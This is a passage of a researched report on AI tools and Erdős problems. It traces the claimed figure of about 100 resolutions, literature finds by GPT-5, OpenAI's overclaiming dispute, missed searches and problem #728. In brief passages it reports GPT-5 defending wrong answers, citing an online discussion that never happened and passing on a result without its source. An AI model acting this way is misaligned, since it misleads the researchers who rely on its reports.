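# AI and the Erdős Problems: The Roughly 100 Resolutions Reported in Early 2026

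## Paul Erdős's problems, the website that tracks them, and the AI tools used on them

The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed to other mathematicians, mostly about whole numbers, networks and ways of arranging finite sets of objects. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a public website, where each has a number and a status such as "open" or "solved". Between October 2025 and February 2026, mathematicians, students and hobbyists tried AI systems on these problems, and by mid-February the press was crediting AI tools with helping to change the status of about 100 of them to "solved". In most of those cases the AI found an already published solution, though in a few it wrote a new proof. The importance of such a result depends a good deal on the problem and on what "open" had meant beforehand.

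### Erdős and his questions

For most of his adult life Erdős had no permanent home. He travelled from university to university, stayed with colleagues, and wrote more than 1,500 papers, many with his hosts. *Paul Erdős*, J. J. O'Connor and E. F. Robertson's biography for MacTutor at the University of St Andrews, describes him as a solver of problems rather than a builder of theories. A correct proof did not satisfy him unless it gave insight into why the result was true.

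Erdős posed problems in research papers, lists of favourite problems, lectures and letters. He offered prizes for some of them with his own money. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the sums ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars. After his death, his friend and fellow mathematician Ronald Graham administered the prizes. The Combinatorics Foundation, a nonprofit, later took over, and it now pays only after a reputable journal has published the solution. Bloom considers the prize a reasonable guide to how hard or interesting Erdős thought a problem was, but warns that Erdős was not always consistent about the amounts.

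Erdős could not always tell a deep problem from a slight one. In an essay on his favourite problems, he compared some to marshmallows, which give a moment's pleasure, and others to acorns, which need new ideas and can grow into something much larger. He would not guarantee that all his favourites were acorns. In the passage that the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* reproduces, he said only that the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of them, which might mean they needed new ideas.

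The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat sheet. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than *n*. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and raised the offer to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, using methods from a distant branch of mathematics.

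Most of the list is less famous than that. Many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy once a person or an AI made a modest effort, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduced a test of AI systems built from harder problems on the list. For that test, Bloom chose the 68 unsolved problems he considered both significant and difficult, about a tenth of those still unsolved in August 2026. Another mathematician would have chosen differently, but the proportion suggests that an unsolved Erdős problem is not necessarily both significant and difficult.

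The lesser Erdős problems are obscure. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that these are mostly individual problems whose solutions need not have broader implications. A mathematician who solves a minor one may not think the solution worth a journal article. Others have solved one in a paper on something else, without knowing that Erdős had posed it.

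### Bloom's website and the label "open"

Bloom started the list in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had simply forgotten. He gathered a couple of hundred and put them online, using ChatGPT to write the site's code. He wrote that he also hoped modern techniques Erdős never knew could resolve many of the obscure problems, leaving a core of hard ones marking the limits of current knowledge.

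Each problem has a page with a statement, a status, references and remarks. In August 2025, at the suggestion of colleagues, Bloom added a comment thread to every page, and a community formed around these threads. An early exchange on problem #1102 concerned sets of numbers that have no repeated prime factor. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier, posted a partial answer he had worked out without AI. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, thought he saw a flaw, but after a rapid exchange van Doorn persuaded him that the argument held. People later posted AI-written proofs in the same threads, where others scrutinized them.

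Problems were changing status well before AI had much to do with it. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" from the start of 2024 to the end of August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of those changes recorded the rediscovery of an old proof rather than new mathematics.

The reason is that "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI gave this working definition in their contribution to a collection of case studies, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). A team led by Google DeepMind quoted it with approval two months later in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Bloom makes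 no stronger claim. A disclaimer on the problem pages describes the status as his current belief, and he advises visitors to do their own literature search before they invest much effort in a problem.

As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". The problem numbers on Bloom's site don't help in finding such papers, because the papers were written before the site existed.

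The problem statement on a page can be unreliable too. Erdős was sometimes ambiguous, and Bloom often rewrites a question into what he considers its clearest form. Feng and colleagues found several problems that an error, either in the transcription or in Erdős's own paper, had made much easier than Erdős presumably intended.

Two people counting the website's open problems on the same day can get slightly different totals, because some problems have labels such as "verifiable" or "falsifiable". These labels mean that a finite calculation could settle the question one way, but nobody has done it yet. Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the site colours these problems red, like any other open problem, although their status is not literally "open".

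In late January 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems, of which 483, or 41%, were solved. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Bloom does not intend to include them all. He includes any problem that Erdős put on a published list of problems or offered money for, and otherwise looks for questions that are interesting and understandable on their own. He also lists a few that other people posed and Erdős liked to repeat. News reports sometimes mistook the site's total for Erdős's whole output. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), for example, says he proposed 1,179 conjectures.

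The list keeps growing, as the counts below show. The last row comes from *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a web page that charts the database over time. Where a source gives only one of the two middle figures, the other follows by subtraction.

| Date | Listed | Open | Solved | Share solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 685 | 420 | 38% | Bubeck and colleagues |
| Late January 2026 | 1,179 | 696 | 483 | 41% | Feng and colleagues |
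| August 2026 | 1,217 | 652 | 565 | 46% | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 645 | 576 | 47% | *Erdős problems in the AI era* |

Between the end of October and late January, the number of solved problems rose by 63. The number of open problems also rose, by 11, because the list gained 74 entries. The totals include solutions of every kind, so they cannot by themselves show how much of the change was due to AI.

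### The AI tools

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Recent models can search the web, and they generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before they answer, sometimes for many minutes. They can still produce false proofs, written as confidently as correct ones, so someone has to check each argument.

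GPT-5 is a large language model that OpenAI released to the public in August 2025 through ChatGPT. Mathematicians first used it on the Erdős problems as a search tool. Finding an old theorem normally means guessing the words its author used or following long chains of references. Sawhney and Sellke could instead paste a problem into GPT-5 and ask for a solution, and the model often found the same idea expressed in different terms. Bubeck and colleagues, half of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledged that it could "confidently make mistakes, ardently defend them", and that its results could depend on small details of the prompt. One of them, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, judged in November 2025 that such models could speed up research but were not yet likely to supply the main idea for a difficult problem.

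OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December 2025. It is a version of GPT-5.2 that uses more computation on each answer, and people used it to find most of the new solutions of January 2026. It was available to anyone with the right ChatGPT subscription, which helps explain why so many of the early results came from students and hobbyists rather than from the AI companies, even though the companies had stronger models in-house.

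Google DeepMind's counterpart is Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model that spends longer on a problem and explores several lines of reasoning at once. In mid-2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) treats this result as the headline news of its time. Google DeepMind built a research agent, Aletheia, on top of Deep Think. An agent runs a model through many steps without waiting for a person in between. Aletheia drafts a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, then uses a verifier, which also works in prose, to filter out drafts that look wrong.

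AlphaEvolve, another Google system, works quite differently. A language model writes a short program that constructs a candidate, the computer scores the candidate, and the system keeps the better programs and has the model vary them, repeatedly. Bubeck and colleagues describe it as suited to search problems with a well-defined objective, meaning a score that a computer can calculate for every attempt. One example is finding how many points can be placed in a grid without creating some forbidden pattern, because every arrangement has a score that the search can try to improve. A question such as whether a statement holds for all whole numbers has no such score, so people used the general-purpose models for questions of that kind.

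Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It is not an AI system. Formalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language, is laborious because a person can write "clearly" or cite a known theorem where Lean requires the full argument or a version of the theorem that someone has already formalized. Formalizing a problem's statement is much less work than formalizing its solution. Google's Formal Conjectures project collects only statements, including many Erdős problems, for people and AI systems to prove or disprove. A proof that Lean accepts does establish the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the question Erdős meant.

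Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, writes proofs in Lean, starting from either a formal statement or an argument in prose. In January 2026 people often used it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument in prose, Aristotle turned it into Lean code, and Lean checked the code. This let amateurs confirm that an argument was valid even if they could not judge it themselves, but it did not tell them whether someone had already published it.

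### From the first finds to the headlines

The first literature identifications, in which AI located a published solution to a problem still marked open, date from September and October 2025. Sawhney's October find for problem #339 prompted him and Sellke to search systematically, and OpenAI publicised ten such solutions the same month. The collection by Bubeck and colleagues appeared on 20 November. From 2 to 9 December, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution, to problem #333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price succeeded with #728, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* dates the first autonomous solution that Tao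 confirmed to 4 January 2026. More solutions followed through January, and Tao started a public wiki page to track them. Feng and colleagues released their results at the end of the month. Scientific American reported the figure of about 100 problems on 12 February, and Semafor repeated it the next day.

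## Where the figure of about 100 comes from

The figure comes from Tao's wiki page of AI contributions. A journalist took it from there for a Scientific American article, which Semafor then condensed. The number is too high as a count of problems that AI helped to solve. The website's records show fewer than 100 problems moving from "open" to "solved" between October and February, with or without help from AI. By a rough estimate, AI had a part in 35 to 65 of them.

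### What the two news reports said

Howlett (2026) wrote in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that AI tools had "helped transfer about 100 Erdős problems into the 'solved' column since October". The piece is the Scientific American article under another of its titles. Howlett attributed the number to a web page Tao had started, and linked to the register.

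Howlett described three kinds of help. Most of it was "a kind of souped-up literature search", like Sawhney's for problem #339. In many other cases, language models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof for an unsolved problem with little human input.

The figure of 100 therefore covers everything from a successful search to a new proof, and Howlett gave a separate number only for the original proofs. Even that number depends on what counts as original. Two weeks earlier, Feng and colleagues had listed eight problems that AI had fully and autonomously resolved, but warned that several of the solutions closely followed earlier human arguments.

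Howlett did not name the 100 problems or explain which of the register's lists he had added up. His phrase "new or improved solutions" suggests that he may have included problems that already had a solution. Those problems would normally have been in the "solved" column beforehand.

Semafor condensed all this to a few sentences under the headline *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems*, writing that AI tools "helped solve around 100 extant problems". It mentioned the literature search and the two original proofs, so an attentive reader could tell that the 100 were not all new mathematics. But it left out the statement that literature search made up the bulk of the help. It wrote instead that ChatGPT had assisted "at first" by finding solutions to "similar problems", which suggests that searching was an early phase that gave way to solving. Sawhney had looked for a published solution to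 the Erdős problem itself, not to a similar one.

Semafor also left out the register as the source, the October starting date, and the solutions that people and AI had worked out together. It omitted Howlett's judgement that no language model had yet contributed a proof that would create a stir if it came from a person. It also omitted what Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had told Howlett, that some people online had "vastly overhyped" every individual result.

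### What the register contains

In early 2026 the register had separate lists for AI-generated solutions, AI solutions that someone later found in print, new AI proofs of problems already solved, joint work by people and AI, literature reviews, formalizations, and secondary uses such as rewriting a proof.

Only some of these can move a problem from "open" to "solved". An AI-generated solution can, even if an earlier solution is found later, because that changes only the credit. Literature reviews and joint work can too, but only if they yield a full solution rather than a partial result. A new proof of a solved problem or a formalization of an existing proof does not change the status.

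A problem can also be on several lists, so adding up the lists counts it more than once. For example, if one person uses ChatGPT to find a forgotten proof and another uses Aristotle to formalize it, the problem appears under both literature reviews and formalizations.

Tao advises against comparing raw counts. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* summarizes some of his reasons. The problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", so a tool that has solved ten easy ones may have achieved less than a tool that has solved one hard one. A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a question can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it. Some solutions that appear to be the first are not, because the "open" labels are unreliable. When people quoted his remarks on the AI solutions out of context, Tao referred readers to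 the caveats on the register.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics with Tao among its senior authors, gives further reasons for caution. The register does not record how many problems people tried without success, so it cannot yield a success rate. Contributors choose what to include, and the entries cover full solutions, partial results, incorrect attempts and unverified claims. An entry can move from one list to another when someone finds earlier work. Because contributors edited the page for months, its current version cannot confirm a journalist's count from February.

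### The tallies from January

In early January 2026 the register listed only one full AI solution to a problem with no known earlier full solution, #728. It also listed about 19 full solutions that AI had found through literature review, so AI had helped to change the status of about 20 problems. Adding the register's 32 formalizations brings the total to about 52, but these formalize proofs that already existed.

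The numbers then rose quickly. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reproduces part of a January TechCrunch report, which drew on information from Neel Somani, a software engineer and startup founder who had just obtained a solution from ChatGPT. Somani found that 15 problems on Bloom's site had changed from "open" to "solved" since Christmas, and that 11 of the solutions explicitly credited AI. According to the same report, Tao's register by then listed eight problems on which AI had made meaningful autonomous progress and six more on which it had found and extended earlier research.

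Those 14 problems differ from Somani's 11 because progress can fall short of a solution and Tao's lists were not limited to the weeks after Christmas. Somani's count is narrower but more useful here, because it covers only problems whose status changed and shows how many of those changes involved AI. No AI was credited for four of the 15, so even in a busy period for AI solutions, people were still settling some problems without acknowledged help from it.

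It is possible to build a rough tally for the end of January from these figures and the results that Feng and colleagues published:

- about 19 full solutions found through literature review by early January
- eight full autonomous solutions, including #728
- five published solutions that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia located
- three problems that Aletheia solved before its human checkers found earlier solutions.

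That makes 35 at most, since Aletheia's finds may overlap with the first group. The count excludes joint work and any solutions that other people found in the literature during January. Originality does not matter here, because any of these solutions would justify changing the label.

Getting from 35 to 100 requires other kinds of entry. The 32 formalizations bring the sum to 67. Bubeck and colleagues reported ten partial results that Sawhney and Mark Sellke had located in the literature (Howlett gives 11), and Aletheia solved parts of three more problems, which brings the sum to 80. The remaining 20 could have come from joint work, new proofs of solved problems, or formalizations added later in January and in February. This is only a reconstruction, and Howlett may have added the lists differently. Given the website's totals, he is very unlikely to have reached 100 by counting full solutions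 alone, which would have required several dozen from joint work in the register.

### What the website's totals allow

The number of solved problems rose by 63 between the end of October and late January. That period excludes nearly all of October, when Sawhney and Sellke did their search.

*Erdős problems in the AI era* fills this gap with monthly figures from saved copies of the database of Erdős problems that Bloom and Tao maintain. These figures give a net rise of 65 for November to January, close to the 63 from the website's own totals.

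| Month | Newly marked solved | Added already solved | Reversed or removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 7 | 3 | +32 |
| November 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| December 2025 | 21 | 9 | 3 | +27 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 8 | 1 | +35 |
| February 2026 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Total | 88 | 24 | 7 | +105 |

The net rise had reached 97 by the end of January and 105 by the end of February. Crediting AI with the whole increase would therefore have given a figure of about 100 in mid-February, but Howlett named the register as his source, not the site's totals.

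But the net rise is the wrong number to compare, because it includes 24 problems that were already marked solved when they were added to the database. Howlett's description fits only problems whose status changed from open to solved. There were 88 of these by the end of February, more than two weeks after his article appeared. Even if AI had contributed to all of them, the total would have been less than 100.

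The monthly figures are also somewhat uncertain. They use the dates of database updates, which may be later than the dates of the solutions. Changes made and undone between two saved copies do not appear, and a problem that changed status twice counts twice. The September copies, which cover only part of the month, add six newly solved problems and bring the total to 94. Even with these uncertainties, AI-assisted changes could reach 100 only if people working without AI solved almost none of the problems.

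AI did solve some of the problems, as Somani's count shows. At the five to six changes a month that Quanta Magazine reported for the period before September 2025, the site would have had about 28 changes in five months. Subtracting 28 from 88 leaves 60 that might be due to AI. Alternatively, if AI contributed to 11 of every 15 changes throughout the period, as it did in the weeks after Christmas, its share of the 88 would be about 65.

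Both estimates are crude and probably somewhat high. The site was attracting more people by late 2025, so solutions without AI may also have become more frequent. Somani's sample comes from the weeks when hobbyists were busiest with GPT-5.2 Pro, when the share of AI solutions was presumably above average. But the tally of 35 is probably too low, because it leaves out all joint work. The true number could be anywhere between that tally and the estimates.

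The changes also came in bursts. There were 28 in October, only three in November, and 49 in December and January combined. The bursts coincide with OpenAI's literature finds and the release of GPT-5.2, which suggests that AI sped up the changes. But the timing cannot show whether any model helped with a given problem, or which one.

### The register at the end of June 2026

Contributors stopped updating the register after 30 June 2026. By then they had reorganized the lists by how significant the human involvement was and whether comparable literature existed. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries. In the table below, "problems" counts each problem once per list, while "entries" includes repeated contributions to the same problem.

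| List | What it contains | Problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human involvement; no comparable literature found | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | No significant human involvement; comparable literature found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | No significant human involvement; comparable literature known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 116 | 132 |
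| Literature search | AI-assisted search for earlier or related work | 77 | 84 |
| Formalization | Proof or result translated into a formal language | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | Help with wording or exposition | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | Help with calculations | 3 | 3 |

The problem counts add up to 507, but the database shows only 140 existing problems newly marked solved, from all causes, between the start of October and the end of June. The sum is more than three times as large because the same problem can appear on several lists and because many entries don't involve a change in a problem's status. The clearest case is formalization, the longest list, which had grown from 32 entries in early January to 185.

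The standalone list comes closest to what a newspaper reader would understand by "AI solved it". It contains 57 problems, up from a single solution in early January, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The January figure covers only full solutions, while the lists that Jiang and colleagues counted also include partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Contributors also judged for themselves whether human involvement was "significant", with no fixed threshold.

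These lists give counts of 57, 77, 116 and 184, each correct under its own definition. The figure of 57 is the most informative about what AI could do without much help, provided it is given with its date and definition. It could still fall, because a problem leaves the standalone list if someone finds a comparable argument in print. Several of AI's January solutions lost that status within weeks.

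## Finding solutions that were already published

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney came across problem #339 on Bloom's website, and it looked too straightforward to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference, but this time he gave the problem to ChatGPT. "It just told me there was a reference", he told Scientific American.

Problem #339 concerns bases of order *r*, which are sets of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most *r* elements of the set, with repeats allowed. The square numbers, for example, are a basis of order four because every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether, for every such basis, the numbers that are sums of exactly *r* different elements make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne had proved that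 they do in the 2003 paper *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*.

That title contains Erdős's name, but a person searching for it would have needed to know that specialists call sums of distinct elements "restricted addition". A person could also have looked through the works citing the 100-page paper of problems in which Erdős and Graham posed the question, but there are roughly 700 of them. GPT-5 Pro found the answer on its first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

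Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI, and together they ran a search for each problem the site listed as open. They gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot, and told it to look online for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. OpenAI's internal tools let them run many searches in parallel and use GPT-5 to filter the replies. They thought anyone could have got similar results for a single problem with ordinary ChatGPT.

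Bubeck and colleagues list what the two found:

- **Published solutions (10):** #223, #339, #494, #515, #621, #822, #883 (the second of its two parts), #903, #1043 and #1079.
- **Partial results (10):** #32, #167, #188, #750, #788, #811, #827, #829, #1011 and #1017.

Howlett and OpenAI's first announcement both count eleven partial results. The eleventh is probably #1041, where the search led to the correction of a misprint in the problem's statement. Bubeck and colleagues list #1041 separately, and ten is the better figure because correcting a problem's statement is not progress towards solving it. They also list #848 separately because Sawhney and Sellke solved it with new mathematics.

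The site had roughly 700 open problems at the time, so the search turned up published solutions for fewer than 2% of them.

### How a solution gets lost

Some solutions are hard to find because they appear in papers that are mainly about something else. Problem #1043, which Erdős and his co-authors posed in a 1958 paper, concerns polynomials whose leading coefficient is 1, and the region of the plane where such a polynomial has absolute value at most 1. They asked whether the region always casts a shadow of length 2 or less in at least one direction. The mathematician Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. But his answer was a brief comment between two theorems, and the paper's review in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical literature, does not mention it. Most of the argument is in an earlier paper of his,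 in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

In other cases the paper proves something slightly different, and the reader has to supply the last step. Problem #750 is about networks of points joined by lines. Erdős wanted a network that cannot be coloured with any finite number of colours without giving two joined points the same colour. He also wanted any *m* of its points to include almost *m*/2 with no lines between them. A 1982 paper constructs a network in which any *m* points include almost *m* that split into two groups, with no lines inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of these points, so it is the set Erdős asked for, up to the small error that the partial result allows. GPT-5 added this last step without being asked, and although the step is easy, a list of search results would not have included it.

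Keyword search is least useful when the question is mainly about a formula. A language model has learned from text in which the same idea appears under different names, so it can restate a problem in another field's vocabulary, search for the restated versions, open the papers and compare their theorems with the original question.

Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, tried this in August 2025 with a theorem that he and his colleagues had proved but not yet made public. The theorem, which came out of a problem in statistics, says that a small number of points can, in a certain sense, approximate a convex region. GPT-5 pointed him to a paper from 2000 on choosing between options when several criteria matter. The paper looked so unrelated that he could have assumed GPT-5 had made up the reference. But when he worked through the paper's proof, he found that it constructed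 the same kind of approximation. He and his colleagues then used the connection to extend their theorem.

### From a 1984 theorem to problem #515

Problem #515 shows how far apart a question and its published answer can be. It concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number *z* given everywhere by a single power series. Polynomials and the exponential function are examples. In 1961, Erdős asked whether every entire function *f* that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every positive number λ.

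The integral is finite only if *f* becomes large quickly enough along the path. For the exponential function, the integral along the positive real axis from zero is 1/λ, but the integral along the imaginary axis is infinite because the function has absolute value 1 everywhere on it. Alfred Huber had shown in 1957 that a suitable path exists for each λ, but his path could change with λ. Erdős wanted a single path that works for every λ.

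Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman proved in 1984, in *On the growth of subharmonic functions along paths*, that such a path exists in a more general setting. Their theorem covers subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is never greater than their average around it. They showed that if a subharmonic function *u* grows fast enough, there is a single path along which the integral of e^(−λu) is finite for every positive λ.

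To get from this theorem to Erdős's question, take *u* to be log|f|. The two integrals are then the same:

e^(−λu) = e^(−λ log|f|) = |f|^(−λ)

If *f* is entire, then *u* = log|*f*| is subharmonic, as the theorem requires. The theorem also requires the largest value of *u* at distance *r* from the origin to grow faster than every multiple of log *r*. If *f* is a polynomial of degree *d*, that value is only about *d* log *r*, so the theorem does not apply. Every other entire function grows fast enough, so the growth condition excludes exactly the functions that Erdős had excluded.

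The theorem can be used here only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows a function to take the value minus infinity, because log|*f*| is minus infinity wherever *f* is zero. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the parts of the paper that let them work out that it does.

The proof builds the path piece by piece. From the start to the end of each piece, *u* grows by at least a fixed factor, so it grows exponentially from one piece to the next. The pieces may get longer too, but Lewis and colleagues limit how fast. Far enough out, e^(−λu) shrinks fast enough to outweigh the growing lengths, however small λ is. The same path works for every λ because it is built without using λ, which only affects how far out this happens.

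The paper never mentions Erdős. It credits the question to Walter Hayman's collection of research problems, and it does not contain the integral Erdős wrote down. It mentions the case *u* = log|f| once, on its second page, to credit an earlier author with part of the result. A specialist who had the paper open could probably have made the connection in minutes, but the difficulty was knowing which paper to open. GPT-5 later found a second source, a 256-page survey that states the connection on page 27.

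### The October 2025 dispute

OpenAI's first announcements of these finds caused a row. On 11 October Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, posted that GPT-5 solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". He was presumably referring to #339. On Friday 17 October he posted about the larger set of finds without explaining that the solutions already existed. About 100,000 people saw that post, according to *Erdosgate*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus.

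Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. He said all of them had "been open for decades". Weil later deleted the post, but Sherwood News quotes it in *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

Many readers understood this to mean that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and that the label "open" had never ruled out such papers. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who replied, "This is embarrassing." OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

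Bubeck also deleted his post and at first said that people had misunderstood him. "Found solutions" can mean finding them in published work, but The Decoder objected that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had done and chose the ambiguous phrase anyway. Weil's post is harder to defend because "previously unsolved" is not ambiguous, and Pommerenke had solved #1043 in 1961, although the problem was still labeled open in 2025.

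In a longer post, Bubeck then conceded that he had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion". He wrote that he had been excited by how such tools could help researchers navigate existing knowledge, and that his remark of 11 October had been tongue-in-cheek. The paper he published with Weil and their co-authors in November is worded much more carefully, describing the ten finds as "previously published solutions" to problems "not previously marked as known".

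In the same exchange, Bloom also called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough" and saw no need to describe it as something else.

### What the searches missed

After the October finds, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to record unsuccessful AI searches on the website too. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to have been published. AI searches have missed several published solutions, which suggests that a failed search is fairly weak evidence.

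One of them is #707, for which Erdős offered $1,000. It concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. In a perfect difference set, the differences also leave every nonzero remainder exactly once when divided by a fixed number. For example, the differences in {1, 2, 4}, taken in both directions, leave the remainders 1 to 6 once each when divided by 7. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a perfect difference set.

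Alexeev and Mixon (2025) disproved this in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* by showing that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} has no such extension. While writing the paper, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample nearly three decades before Erdős first posed the question in 1976. The entry for #707 in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection gives Hall's set as {1, 3, 9, 10, 13} and dates it to 1947. Tao's register records this as a published solution that the AI tools had failed to find. Because Hall's paper predates the question, a person looking through later papers that cite Erdős would not have found it among them either.

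The register records a similar miss for #434. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 434* describes the problem as choosing *k* numbers, none larger than *n*, so that as many whole numbers as possible are not sums of the chosen ones. The chosen numbers can be thought of as coin values: with coins worth 3 and 5, one cannot pay exactly 1, 2, 4 or 7. Mathematicians have studied such questions under several names, so a language model ought to be good at finding earlier results.

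For #330, the register instead records inaccurate output. The problem, as stated in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 330*, is to find a basis in which every element is needed to represent a substantial share of the whole numbers.

Sawhney and Sellke's own search was not exhaustive either. Google's Gemini later found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solves #1089. The website already listed more than 1,100 problems in October, so Sawhney and Sellke had presumably asked GPT-5 about #1089.

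Some of the literature is also not online. A note quoted on Hacker News describes a theorem that the writer could find in print only in a 1966 book, on pages 242 to 244. The note suggests that this is why mathematicians rarely cite the theorem and why AI tools did not know it. Searching the web would have been little help.

Wrongly reported solutions seem to have been less of a problem than missed ones. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Timothy Gowers, who used GPT-5 in his own research, also found that it rarely invented references, and that even the invented ones could lead to real papers. But Sawhney and Sellke do not report how many poor leads the automatic filter removed before they looked, so their results do not show how often the model itself was wrong.

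### More than a search engine?

Howlett described most of this help as "souped-up literature search". Andrew Sutherland told him it would be a mistake to call the models "just a search engine". Sutherland said a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

Howlett is right about where the mathematics came from, because in each of the ten October cases a person had done the work, sometimes more than 40 years earlier. Sutherland's own example is also a kind of search, since the model supplied a known result and he supplied the proof, but he did not have to know what to search for. An ordinary search engine also would not have helped with the missing step in #750 or the check on the definition in #515.

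Bubeck and colleagues write that the finds required "a genuine understanding of mathematics". That is a strong conclusion to draw from these cases. Once someone has the right paper for #515, the remaining argument is short, and the paper for #339 has Erdős's name in its title. Sawhney and Sellke did not compare GPT-5 with an expert who spent the same time on a conventional search. Sellke also worked for OpenAI, whose model they were praising, and Sawhney had joined him there by February 2026.

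These searches can be useful whether or not the model understands anything. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, Tao was using AI to search the literature by March 2026 and judged that in mathematics and theoretical physics it now "saves more time than it wastes".

Unlike a search engine, a language model can also pass on a result without its source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in error-correcting codes, unconnected with Erdős, that had interested them for years. It first gave a wrong answer and argued for it, at one point citing an online discussion that never took place. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof of half of what they needed. They worked out the other half themselves and believed they had a new theorem.

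They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to Alon's. When someone started over with GPT-5 Pro, this time asking for information about the problem, it cited Alon's paper and the theorem number.

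## Problem #728: how the proof works and how it was obtained

Problem #728 was the first Erdős problem that users of Bloom's website agreed an AI had solved autonomously and for which nobody could find a published solution. Kevin Barreto got an argument in prose from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the site's most frequent contributors, then turned the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

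### The question and its wording

The factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Problem #728 is about how large the gap *a*+*b*−*n* can be when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a*+*b*−*n*)! without remainder.

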